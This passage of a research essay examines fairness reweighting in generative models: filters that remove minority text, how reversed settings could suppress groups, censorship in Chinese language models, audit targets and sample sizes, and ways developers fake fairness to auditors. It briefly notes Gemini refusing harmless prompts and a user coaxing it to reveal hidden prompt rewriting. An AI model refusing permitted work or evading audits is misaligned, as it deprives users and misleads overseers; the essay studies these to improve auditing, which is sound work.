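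A more recent audit casts doubt on the filters' accuracy. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students review 500 sentences from the web and consider the harm of keeping or removing each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be lower.

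In the same audit, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people that at least one of four filters had flagged, compared with 48.5% for sentences mentioning cisgender people. The blocklist therefore plays a larger part in removing text about transgender people than text about cisgender people, but the rates do not measure what proportion of all text about either group it removes.

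Removing minority groups' text is hardest to defend when quality filters do it, because they are not designed to find abuse. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, compared the filter scores for slang terms in Dolma, a large text collection, with how well a language model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing them. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, but its performance was not significantly related to toxicity scores. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that removing "low-quality" text can harm a community more than removing toxic text does.

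Some of the losses are avoidable. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised seven languages, including Telugu and Maori, from less than 0.3% of the training data each to 1% each. The models improved on those languages with minimal loss on widely used ones. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a model repeatedly selects its own training data. The paper warns of a bias towards "popular or hegemonic views" and suggests filtering subgroups at different levels.

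A developer could set a quality filter's threshold separately for each group so that all groups pass at the same rate, which keeps every relative weight at 1. With a harm filter, however, equal pass rates in the example with 20% and 2% abuse would mean either keeping abusive documents about the group or discarding harmless documents about everyone else.

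## Whether the published tools make deliberate erasure easier

The same formula can raise or lower a group's share, but raising it costs the developer far more. Survey statisticians measure this cost with Kish's effective sample size, which R Documentation's *Effective Sample Size and Weighting Efficiency* describes as a common gauge of how much weighting adds to uncertainty and error:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

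The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of examples when the weights are equal, and falls when a few heavily weighted examples have a large influence on the result.

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 majority examples and 1,000 minority examples. Weighting it to 50/50 requires a weight of about 0.56 for each majority example and 5 for each minority example. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 27,800, which gives an effective sample size of 3,600. Weighting it to 99/1 requires weights of 1.1 and 0.1. The squares then add up to only 10,900, and the effective sample size is about 9,170.

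| Split in the data | Target | Minority weight | Effective sample out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 90/10 | 99/1 | 0.1 | 9,170 |
| 90/10 | 100/0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 99/1 | 50/50 | 50 | 396 |
| 99/1 | 100/0 | 0 | 9,900 |

Even deleting the minority group entirely leaves 2.5 times as many effective examples as correcting its share. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, deletion leaves 25 times as many.

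Effective sample size is a rough guide. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, an article from Statistics Canada, notes that unequal weights can make some surveys more efficient. Effective sample size also describes the whole dataset. The minority has 1,000 equally weighted examples whatever the target, but half of the output depends on them at 50/50 and only a hundredth at 99/1. The low effective sample size for correction therefore indicates a risk of repetitive or poor images of the amplified group, which someone trying to suppress that group has no reason to worry about.

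The same problem with scarce data appears in training runs. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often training uses each language. A language with n examples gets a share proportional to n^(1/τ), so τ = 1 keeps the original proportions and higher values even them out. Raising τ from 1 to 5 increases Romanian's share from 1.5% to 30%. At τ = 5, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. It fit the Romanian training sentences so closely that it got worse on new ones. To address this, the researchers propose starting with a high temperature and later returning to 1.

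Suppressing Romanian would not require such a schedule. Li and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 100, but the formula also accepts values below 1. At τ = 0.5, it squares each language's size, which would cut a language from 10% of the training text to 1.2%, and Romanian from 1.5% to about 0.02%.

The difference is greatest at the extremes. A weight of zero removes every example that a developer can identify as belonging to a group, but no weight can restore a group that is absent from the data. Choi and colleagues therefore assume that their biased and reference datasets cover the same kinds of images.

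### Do weights keep their effect in large networks?

These calculations assume that weights change what a network learns, and for classifiers that assumption can fail. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with very different weights labelled about the same proportion of new images as dogs. The effect also faded when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, when three or four is the usual amount of training.

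When a network can classify every training example correctly, it doesn't have to sacrifice some examples to get others right, so the weights have little effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained how this effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the result to methods that adjust the weights during training.

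There are exceptions. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the failures all involved one family of loss functions. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores part of the weights' effect. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), confirmed this only for balanced training data, where a developer needs weights least.

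When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, their networks assigned more new images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the shift. Giving examples a weight of zero amounts to deleting them, so the effect should last too. A developer who wants to correct an imbalance has no weight setting with an equally lasting effect.

Generators probably respond to weights for longer than classifiers do, because even a very large diffusion model has to average over many possible images. Kim and colleagues tested this on small photographs by raising their fixed weights to different powers. As the power increased, the imbalance in the outputs fell and image quality got worse, in almost constant proportion. Their results for celebrity faces are weaker evidence, because the weighted models also trained on the balanced reference images and the unweighted model did not.

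Results from text models support the same conclusion. In Li and colleagues' translation models, weighting the loss eventually gave the same results as repeating the data, while training in the original proportions left the model worse at Romanian. Large language models are also usually trained on each text only once, whereas the weights stopped mattering in BERT only after 100 or more passes. Weights can therefore probably suppress a group in a generator as well as amplify it, but deleting the group's data is a more reliable way to erase it.

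### The argument that the tools add little

Anyone who controls a model's training can delete a group's data directly, without knowing anything about density ratios or discrepancy scores. On this view, publishing a fairness method gives a would-be censor only a more complicated way to do the same thing, while it helps other developers with the harder task of amplifying a group. Much of the research supports this argument because it aims to get more out of scarce examples, which suppression does not require.

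Deletion does not have to be precise either. Suppose a classifier mislabels 4% of the images in a group and 4% of those outside it. Deleting every image it assigns to the group would cut the group's share of the dataset from 10% to about 0.5%, while removing only 4% of the other images.

The argument is strong for a company that trains its own model, can recognise the group in its data and does not fear an audit, but weaker for a censor who lacks one of those advantages.

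### What the tools could add

Some of the tools work without group labels, so a censor could apply them to unsorted data, but that ability now adds little. The discrepancy score works poorly for this purpose because it detects hats far better than pale skin. A skewed reference dataset could target any group, and assembling a small one would have saved a lot of work when people had to label images by hand. But programs can now label the people in huge datasets, as Girrbach and colleagues did with LAION-400M, and a censor who can afford to train a large generator can probably afford to label its data.

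The tools make more difference to people who download a finished model, because those people have no control over its training data. The code for Um and Ye's sampler is public, and applying the guidance at every second step instead of every step cut generation time by 37.7% with little effect on the results, so computing time is not much of a barrier. Negative guidance strengths would push images towards common features, as Um and Ye warn, but their published comparison covers only strengths of 0, 2 and 6. The best evidence that reversal works comes from minority guidance and Boost-and-Skip, but nobody showed that reversing either method removed a chosen group.

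An ordinary prompt is a simpler way to exclude a group that has a name than the published tools are. Anyone running an open model can add a description to every prompt, or list a group among the things to avoid. Tools such as Fair Diffusion add modestly to this by making the resulting proportions more predictable.

Copying a model also does not spread this kind of suppression. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes restrictions in the software around a model, which apply only to one provider's service, from restrictions in the model's parameters, which are copied with the model. A reversed sampler leaves the parameters unchanged, so it affects only the images that people make with it.

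Partial reductions are harder to notice than complete erasure. If a group normally appears in 10% of images, a sample of about 50 can reveal its complete loss, but detecting a fall to 5% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 200, even if the auditor knows the normal share. A censor doesn't need a reweighting tool to make a partial reduction, though, since deleting half of the group's examples at random would cut its share from 10% to 5.3%. The tools let a censor reach a chosen share more precisely, which matters little if the aim is only to avoid attention.

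Research on models that describe images supports the worry about subtle suppression, though it does not involve fairness tools. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open models, seven of them Chinese, on politically sensitive subjects. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% of answers, while answers that advanced the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. Across all nine models, a keyword search caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers. The newer Qwen models also differ in size and design, and their answers are about four times as long, which may explain part of the rise.

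A developer who reversed a tool's setting to erase a minority group could also present the change as an improvement in quality. But the same could be said of ordinary data filters, which developers already use routinely.

Official accounts of political restriction use the language of safety and legality, and a censor who can appeal to either has little need to appeal to fairness. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite a report from China's internet regulator that the company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages, to keep its data compliant and legal. Yang and colleagues mention ChineseSafe, a set of 205,000 test items that treats political content as a category of safety.

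### Deliberate suppression in language models

The clearest evidence of deliberate suppression comes from politically restricted language models. It concerns what the models will output about minorities, not how often they depict them.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. Twenty-three were about ethnic issues, such as mass detentions in Xinjiang and the demolition of Tibetan monasteries, and 12 were about religious issues, such as Falun Gong and underground Catholic churches. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, while the American models refused at most 2.8%. The paper's supporting information shows that BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues. It refused questions about religious issues somewhat less often,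 and the other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution cannot fully explain the gap on the political ones.

The companies appear to have used several methods. The regulator's report describes data selection at BaiChuan and credits other companies, including 360, with blocking politically sensitive output more accurately. Pan and Xu also saw output blocking in Baidu's Ernie Bot, which responded to certain questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the conversation. China's rules require companies to restrict such content, but Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Researchers also cannot tell from such tests whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from hidden instructions that a company adds to the user's prompt.

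The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's censorship most likely comes from tuning, which is further training that shapes how a model answers. *R1dacted* (2025) used 10,030 prompts that R1 censors to test DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave stock answers favourable to China to 12.9% of them and refused 0.5%. Some difference between the models was unavoidable, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censors. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that R1's restrictions persist across languages and pass to models trained to imitate it, which a filter in DeepSeek's own online service could not explain by itself.

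In other cases, the method is unknown. Yang and colleagues tested models with pictures, including some related to Xinjiang, Tibet, religion and ethnicity. One answer called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". Overall, 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers advanced the Chinese government's account, compared with 4.0% for the two other models. With so few models, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The true rates are probably higher, because the AI system that judged the answers missed more than half of the slanted answers that human experts identified. The researchers did not look for the mechanism inside the models.

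*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) comes closer to showing a mechanism. It identified an internal feature associated with Chinese government control and political movements. A model with this feature turned up answered a question about the Uyghurs by praising the government's policies in Xinjiang and urging other countries to avoid "unfounded accusations". A single feature can therefore steer how a model presents a minority, but the experiment does not show whether anyone created that feature on purpose.

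Some of the slant also reaches models whose developers may not have set out to suppress anyone. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the two models from outside China gave slanted answers to 1.6% of English prompts and 6.4% of Chinese ones. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it covered. One likely source is training text that the state has shaped by controlling what people can publish. Fortune (2026), reporting on a study in *Nature* of Chinese media in an open training dataset, noted that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

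Restrictions can also be narrower than a whole group or topic. Liu and colleagues gave ten models requests that differed only in where a political activity took place. The Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The researchers could not tell whether the refusals came from the models or from filters in the services, although openly released models showed the same difference between settings. If a model applied the same distinction to a minority, it might describe the group's culture freely but refuse to help its members organise. An audit based on general questions would miss this.

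Models from outside China also withhold political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. Models from all three groups refused to answer or selectively omitted information, mostly in ways tailored to the provider's home audience. The study does not cover minorities.

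None of this research documents deliberate suppression of sexual minorities. Neither Pan and Xu's questions nor Yang and colleagues' ten topics mention them, so these studies provide no evidence either way. A filter using a general list of rude words removed pages that mentioned sexual orientation from the C4 dataset, but this does not show an intention to exclude anyone.

None of these cases involves a published reweighting tool or a sampler that steers towards rare images. The companies could select data, tune models and block outputs without them. This fits the argument that fairness tools do little to make erasure easier, but it is weak evidence because the researchers studied answers to political questions, not changes in the proportions of groups in generated images. If a company quietly gave a group's examples less weight, there would be no refusals to count. Inspecting the dataset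 might not show what had happened either, since research on covertly biased training data suggests that harmful material can look harmless.

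## Telling corrective use from harmful use

Whether a developer is correcting an imbalance or creating one depends on how the group was represented before reweighting, which neither the method's code nor the weights show. A relative weight below 1 lowers a group's share of the outputs, which corrects an imbalance if the group was overrepresented and otherwise creates or deepens one.

Image generators tend to draw chief executives as men, but some language models tend to write them as women. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six leading language models to invent a US chief executive, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77–100% of the characters were women. Suppose two developers each give women a relative weight of 1/3. By the share formula, a model that started with 77% women would drop to 53%, and one that started with 20% would drop to 8%. Most people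 would call the first drop a correction and the second a harm, although the weight is the same.

Even that judgement assumes some idea of the right share, which can't be found by counting a model's outputs. Zheng and colleagues call this the "missing-target problem".

### Four targets for one profession

A developer could aim for images of US chief executives to match the demographic proportions of the original training data, of actual US chief executives, or of the US population. The developer could also aim for equal shares of each group, or for images that match the facts of the context a prompt describes.

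The table shows how a developer who gave women a relative weight of 4, and so raised their share from 20% to 50%, would be judged against each target. Zheng and colleagues cite the figures for the workforce and for residents. The figures for the original data and the historical prompt are assumptions.

| Target | Women's share under the target | Error before (20% women) | Error after (50% women) |
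|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20% | None | 30 points too high |
| Current chief executives | 33.0% | 13 points too low | 17 points too high |
| US residents | 49.8% | 29.8 points too low | 0.2 points too high |
| Equal shares | 50% | 30 points too low | None |
| Context: railway executives in 1890 | About 0% | 20 points too high | 50 points too high |

Judged by the workforce, the corrected model is slightly further from the target than the uncorrected one.

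The best argument for matching the original data's proportions is that it limits the developer's power, because the developer does not have to sort people into categories or decide how many of each there should be. The original data is also the natural target when developers undo a distortion they introduced, as OpenAI did after its filters removed pictures of women. However, a group that is underrepresented on the web stays underrepresented, and Choi and colleagues doubt that any dataset is free of bias.

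Workforce statistics are public, and the developer cannot adjust them to suit a model. They also fit the common expectation that a picture of a job should resemble the people who do it. Gupta and Brown used them as their standard and found that the share of women in generated images was, on average, 20–46 percentage points lower than in the matching occupations. Zheng and colleagues object that these statistics reflect unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination, so using them as a target means aiming to reproduce the results of those inequalities. They accept that goal for a simulation of the labour market, but not for an open request to invent a character.

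For open requests, Zheng and colleagues prefer that groups appear in proportion to their share of residents. An invented chief executive is not a real person, so no single character can be wrong. Over many requests, however, a model determines which kinds of people can appear in the role at all. The prompt names a country, so its residents are the people whose inclusion matters, and nothing in the prompt justifies counting some more than others. If each resident counts equally, each group should appear in proportion to its share of the population, whatever the role. Zheng and colleagues present these steps as premises that others may reject. An advertisement aimed at a particular audience, for instance, might call for a different population.

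When images match population shares, small groups rarely appear. If a group makes up 2% of residents, a user who looks at ten images has an 82% chance of seeing nobody from it. Equal shares avoid this and require no population statistics, which helps when a developer does not know where a user lives or what a prompt refers to.

The drawback of equal shares is that they depend on how someone draws the categories. With five racial categories, each gets 20%, but splitting one in two would reduce every share to 16.7%. *EquiSteer* (2026) steers image generators towards equal shares of five racial categories. In images labelled by people, the white share fell from 66–68% to about 15%, and every other category rose to at least 14%. This is a large improvement if the target is 20%, but if the target is to match a country where 60% of people are white, the same change turns an excess of about 7 points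 into a shortfall of about 45.

For gender, equal shares and the US population give almost the same target, but for other attributes the two can differ greatly. Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 characters with six models, covering six roles in 12 places. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' distance from the population-based targets was between 0.508 and 0.606. When the researchers scored the same characters against equal shares instead, the individual scores changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model.

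The case for matching the facts of the context is strongest when a prompt describes a particular time, place or event. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which can only be realistic if the people in them resemble those cities' residents. Accuracy about the past can also protect the groups missing from the picture. Showing an 1890 railway boardroom as half women would hide the fact that companies excluded women. But matching the context gives little guidance for a prompt as vague as "a successful person".

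### The Gemini dispute

In February 2024, a public argument about Google's Gemini chatbot concerned the difference between a general target and the facts of a specific context. Fortune (2024) reported that images of a Black George Washington and racially diverse Nazi soldiers had spread widely online. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable".

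In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan defended variety for general requests, such as football players, but said that users who named a type of person or a historical setting should get what they asked for.

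Raghavan attributed the errors to the tuning of the Gemini feature, not to data reweighting. Google had built the feature on top of a separate image model, Imagen 2. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, Gemini probably added terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a user's prompt before passing it to the image model. The evidence included one user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process. OpenAI had been adding such terms to prompts, without showing them to users, since July 2022.

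Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* gave two reasons why companies rewrite prompts this way. A chatbot often has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see, so varied images are more likely to satisfy them. Rewriting also compensates for a lack of diversity in the training data. Some correction was needed. When Baum and Villasenor asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times that spring, it produced what appeared to be a young white man every time.

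In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the same conflict in other generators. They asked for pictures of the participants in historical events, with and without an added request for diversity. In the 600 tests about race, they checked whether each image correctly included or left out each of seven racial categories. DALL·E 3 was right 64.9% of the time without the added request and about 56.5% with it. When a language model first looked up the facts on Wikipedia and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to about 69%, even with the request for diversity.

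The generator therefore made many errors about race before anyone asked for diversity. A developer can reduce the conflict by checking the context first. The scores are approximate because they rely on a classifier that assigns race by appearance and on historical labels from a language model. Two people checked a sample of those labels and judged about 93% correct.

### When a correction does harm

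A well-meant correction can overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested prompts written to reduce stereotypes. With the image generator Grok-2, the share of women rose from 0% to 100% among both chief executives and software engineers, but only from 0% to 10% among athletes. The share of white people among nurses fell from 70% to 0%. Each figure comes from only ten images, so the real changes may be smaller. A generator that shows women up to about 26% of the time could plausibly show none in ten images.

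In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated medical data to show that reweighting can also help one group by harming another. They studied classifiers rather than generators. The classifiers predicted who had a condition, and the researchers measured how often the predictions missed true cases in each of two groups. They created 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and prevalence, the proportion of a group that has the condition.

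The researchers used a standard weighting method that makes group membership and outcome statistically independent in the training data. The weight of each example is

w = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

In the most harmful case, a minority made up 20% of the people, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. The formula gives true cases a weight of about 0.79 in the minority and 1.07 in the majority. The classifier therefore underestimates how common the condition is in the minority.

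| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, minority | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Missed cases, majority | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| Gap between the groups | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

Reweighting improved fairness by the usual measure, the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases. But about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority. The minority's rate of missed cases rose by 6.1 percentage points, which amounts to 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen a fairer model and no downside.

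The pattern held for six types of classifier, with the minority's rate of missed cases rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. For one of them, a decision tree, the two groups' rates had been almost equal, and reweighting made the minority's rate 4.3 points higher than the majority's.

The method harms small groups more because it pulls every group towards the overall prevalence, which is close to the larger group's. When the higher-prevalence group was the majority, its missed cases rose by only 2.0 points.

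Reweighting can also correct an injustice. In the simulations where the minority had the lower prevalence, it reduced the group's missed cases by 11.2 points. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which doctors screen women from ethnic minorities less often. If the records miss many of these women's cases, their group will seem to have a low prevalence, and raising its predicted risk may bring the predictions closer to the truth. The simulations assumed accurate records, but with real data a developer has to find out how the records were produced before deciding whether reweighting would be corrective or harmful.

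An overall score for a generator can also hide a loss to one group, since quality scores can rise when the output becomes less diverse. Amplifying a group can also reduce the variety within it, because examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues, who studied overlapping identities, object to some attempts to use synthetic faces to make up for scarce examples. They write that the results can feel akin to blackface, and they leave open whether using such images only for training would be acceptable.

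### What an audit can measure

An audit of a generator should start by comparing groups' shares of the output before and after reweighting. The auditor needs both versions of the model and should run them with the same prompts and settings. With only the reweighted version, the auditor can tell that a group is rare but not whether reweighting made it rare. The comparison should cover every group, because shrinking a majority can help some minorities much more than others.

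The auditor should also measure diversity within each group. Suppose a generator used to show women in one out of five images of chief executives, with many ages and settings, and now shows them in half of those images, but always as the same young woman in the same office. Measuring only the share of women would make this look like a complete success.

Shares for single attributes can also hide missing combinations. A set of 50 images of light-skinned women and 50 of dark-skinned men is evenly split by both gender and skin tone but contains no dark-skinned women. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating at the finest level possible and showing the uncertainty for small groups. Developers of fairness methods seldom do this. Of 26 widely cited papers proposing such methods, Wang and colleagues found 16 whose methods could handle more than two groups, and only seven of those 16 reported results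 for several kinds of identity.

They also warn against relying on the largest difference between any two groups, a common measure that doesn't show which group is worst off. In their tests on US census data, the groups with the lowest rates of favourable outcomes also tended to be the ones whose favourable outcomes the models missed most often, even after fairness training. An auditor of a generator could similarly check whether the same groups remain the rarest after each correction.

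Finally, the auditor can compare the outputs with a target that the developer declared in advance. *Who Defines Fairness?* records the target, its sources and a confidence score for each prompt. When the target is a set of skin-tone shares, the paper measures the error as

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the share of skin tone i in the outputs and qᵢ is its target share. A score of 0 means that the two match. Like the fairness discrepancy, it measures obedience to the target, whether or not the target is fair. In the paper's illustration, a language model proposes a target for doctors that is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black, with the rest in other groups. A generator that followed it exactly would show a Black doctor in about one image out of 17. Declaring that figure lets people object to it, but the paper acknowledges that its method does not prevent biased targets.

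### Errors, invisible identities and small samples

All these measurements depend on labels, and labeling errors can make a suppressed group look less suppressed. In the earlier example, a classifier that mislabels 4% of images made a group with a true share of 1.2% appear to have about 5%. If the group's share was 10% before the change, the same classifier would have measured it as 13.2%. The true share would have fallen by a factor of about eight, but the measured share would have fallen by a factor of less than three. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this, but rates measured on photographs may not hold for generated images.

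Some identities do not show in a picture. *Who Defines Fairness?* measures skin tone instead of race because nobody can reliably infer race from appearance. But skin tone is not a substitute for race, so a generator could meet a skin-tone target and still leave out an ethnic group. Religion and sexual orientation often have no visible sign. An audit that looked for visible signs of them would score a generator highest if it drew every member of a group with the same stereotyped clothes or symbols.

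Many written characters do not state their identity, so Zheng and colleagues also report the proportion of outputs they could classify. If only ten characters out of 1,000 mention a religion and five of those are Muslim, a share of "50% Muslim" describes only those ten.

Small groups need large samples. A common approximation for the number of images needed from each version of a model is

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

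where p₁ and p₂ are the group's shares before and after the change. This gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose that dark-skinned women make up 2% of a generator's doctors and that a change cuts their share to 1%. The formula gives about 2,300 images from each version, or 4,600 in all. For a fall from 10% to 5%, it gives about 430 from each. That is more than the 200 or so that suffice when the auditor already knows the group's normal share, because here the auditor must estimate both shares.

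Many published audits are much smaller. Gupta and Brown used 100 images for each combination of occupation and model, which is enough to show that a generator draws far fewer women scientists than the workforce contains. But 100 images would include nobody from a group 13% of the time if its true share were 2%, and 37% of the time if it were 1%. An auditor who found nobody from the group therefore could not tell whether its share had halved.

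### Evidence chosen by the audited party

An audit can also be misled by evidence chosen to make an organisation look fair. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) showed that a dishonest organisation could publish a selection of its own decisions that looked fair and closely resembled the full set. In experiments with simulated data and two real datasets, on criminal reoffending and income, the deception succeeded every time, even when the person checking had an independent sample from the same population.

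Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion about audits in which a company gives the auditor part of its data and a public authority can check whether that part is representative. Some manipulated samples passed the statistical tests, so the authority needs access to the full dataset on request to check properly. They also note that several known ways of faking fairness closely resemble methods for reducing bias, including reweighting. A developer can therefore use similar mathematics to make a model more balanced or only to make the data shown to auditors look balanced.

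A company could also pass an honest audit and then change its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could add if its new model only had to give the same answers as before on the cases that the auditor had checked. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In the worst case, this difference can grow by at least

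(N − B) / s_max,

where N is the number of decisions that the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number that the auditor checked and s_max is the size of the larger group. Take two groups of 1,000 people, in each of which half receive a favourable decision. There are then 1,000 decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them. After an audit of 200 cases, the company could still raise the difference from 0 to 80 percentage points. In tests with real classifiers the manipulation was less extreme than this, but larger audits only reduced it and did not eliminate it.

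A model provider has to falsify fewer audit answers to hide unfairness when one group is much smaller than the other, according to calculations in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026). The paper's proposed audit mixes in additional test cases, known as canaries, so that a dishonest provider has to falsify more answers, which makes the cheating easier to detect.

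All of this research concerns systems that make decisions about people. With a generator, someone could mislead an audit just by choosing the prompts. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", the system added the word "diverse" to the detailed prompt it wrote for itself, and slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", it did not add the word, and the images generally lacked diversity. A company that reported only the first result would misrepresent the product, even if the report was accurate. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing their own prompts, testing the version the public uses, and repeating the test after updates.

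### Intent, effect and disclosure

Whether reweighting has harmed a group depends mostly on its effect on the outputs, which an auditor can measure without knowing anyone's motives. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, the developer's good intentions would not have helped the minority patients. But Zheng and colleagues stress that a measured distance from a target is evidence of unfairness only with a further argument about why that distance is wrong.

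Intent matters more for blame and for predicting what a developer will do next. It seldom shows in the code, since a filter or a low noise setting may serve an ordinary purpose such as better image quality. A developer's response after learning of the effect is better evidence. OpenAI measured the damage from its filters and largely repaired it, and Google withdrew a feature that had produced historically false images. If a developer saw that a group had nearly vanished and could easily restore it but chose not to, it would be hard to tell whether the developer had planned the loss.

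Requiring developers to disclose their target before anyone counts the images makes it harder for them to choose a justification that fits the result. In the example of the chief executives, a developer with no declared target could defend 20% women by appealing to the original data, 33% by appealing to the workforce, and 50% by appealing to equal shares. A declared target can still be harmful. A plan to show a group in 1% of images when it makes up 10% of the population would be unfair even if it were published. Secrecy does not prove a harmful purpose, since OpenAI hid its additions to prompts while trying to show a wider range of people. But when the target is secret, outsiders have to infer it from the outputs, and a result of 33% women could come from a deliberate match to the workforce, a failed attempt at equal shares or no target at all.

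## What researchers and developers disclose and release

Many of the warnings about reversed settings appear in papers written after machine-learning conferences began asking authors about harm. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that authors discuss the negative as well as positive effects of their work when submitting it for peer review. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, introduced a requirement that every paper include a broader impact statement.

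A year later, the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist. The conference chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Lee and colleagues presented their discrepancy score at the 2021 conference.

### The rules in 2026

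NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, but not a broader impacts section. Authors can discuss harms in an appendix or in the main text, where the discussion and the experiments must fit within the same nine pages.

NeurIPS tells authors in its checklist guidelines to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use. For example, someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who invents a general method for training networks need not. A tool that changes group shares has a very direct path to harm, because a user can suppress a group just by changing a setting. However, authors may answer "no" when asked whether they discussed negative impacts, and this is generally not grounds for rejection.

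The checklist also has a question about safeguards for released models with a high risk of misuse and for datasets scraped from the internet. A weighting formula or a sampler is neither, so its developers could reasonably answer that the question does not apply.

ICML, another leading conference, does require an impact statement. But if a paper's consequences are those of machine-learning research in general, authors may copy a standard statement that there are many, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". On its *Research Ethics* page, ICML encourages authors to propose ways to reduce risks and accepts that speculative uses of general-purpose methods may fall outside a paper's scope. At both conferences, ethics reviewers can comment on a paper, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

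### What authors write

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the ethics statements from all 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", including 25% of theoretical papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. On average, each statement used 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". These counts are a crude measure of emphasis, since an author can use "negative" to deny any negative effects.

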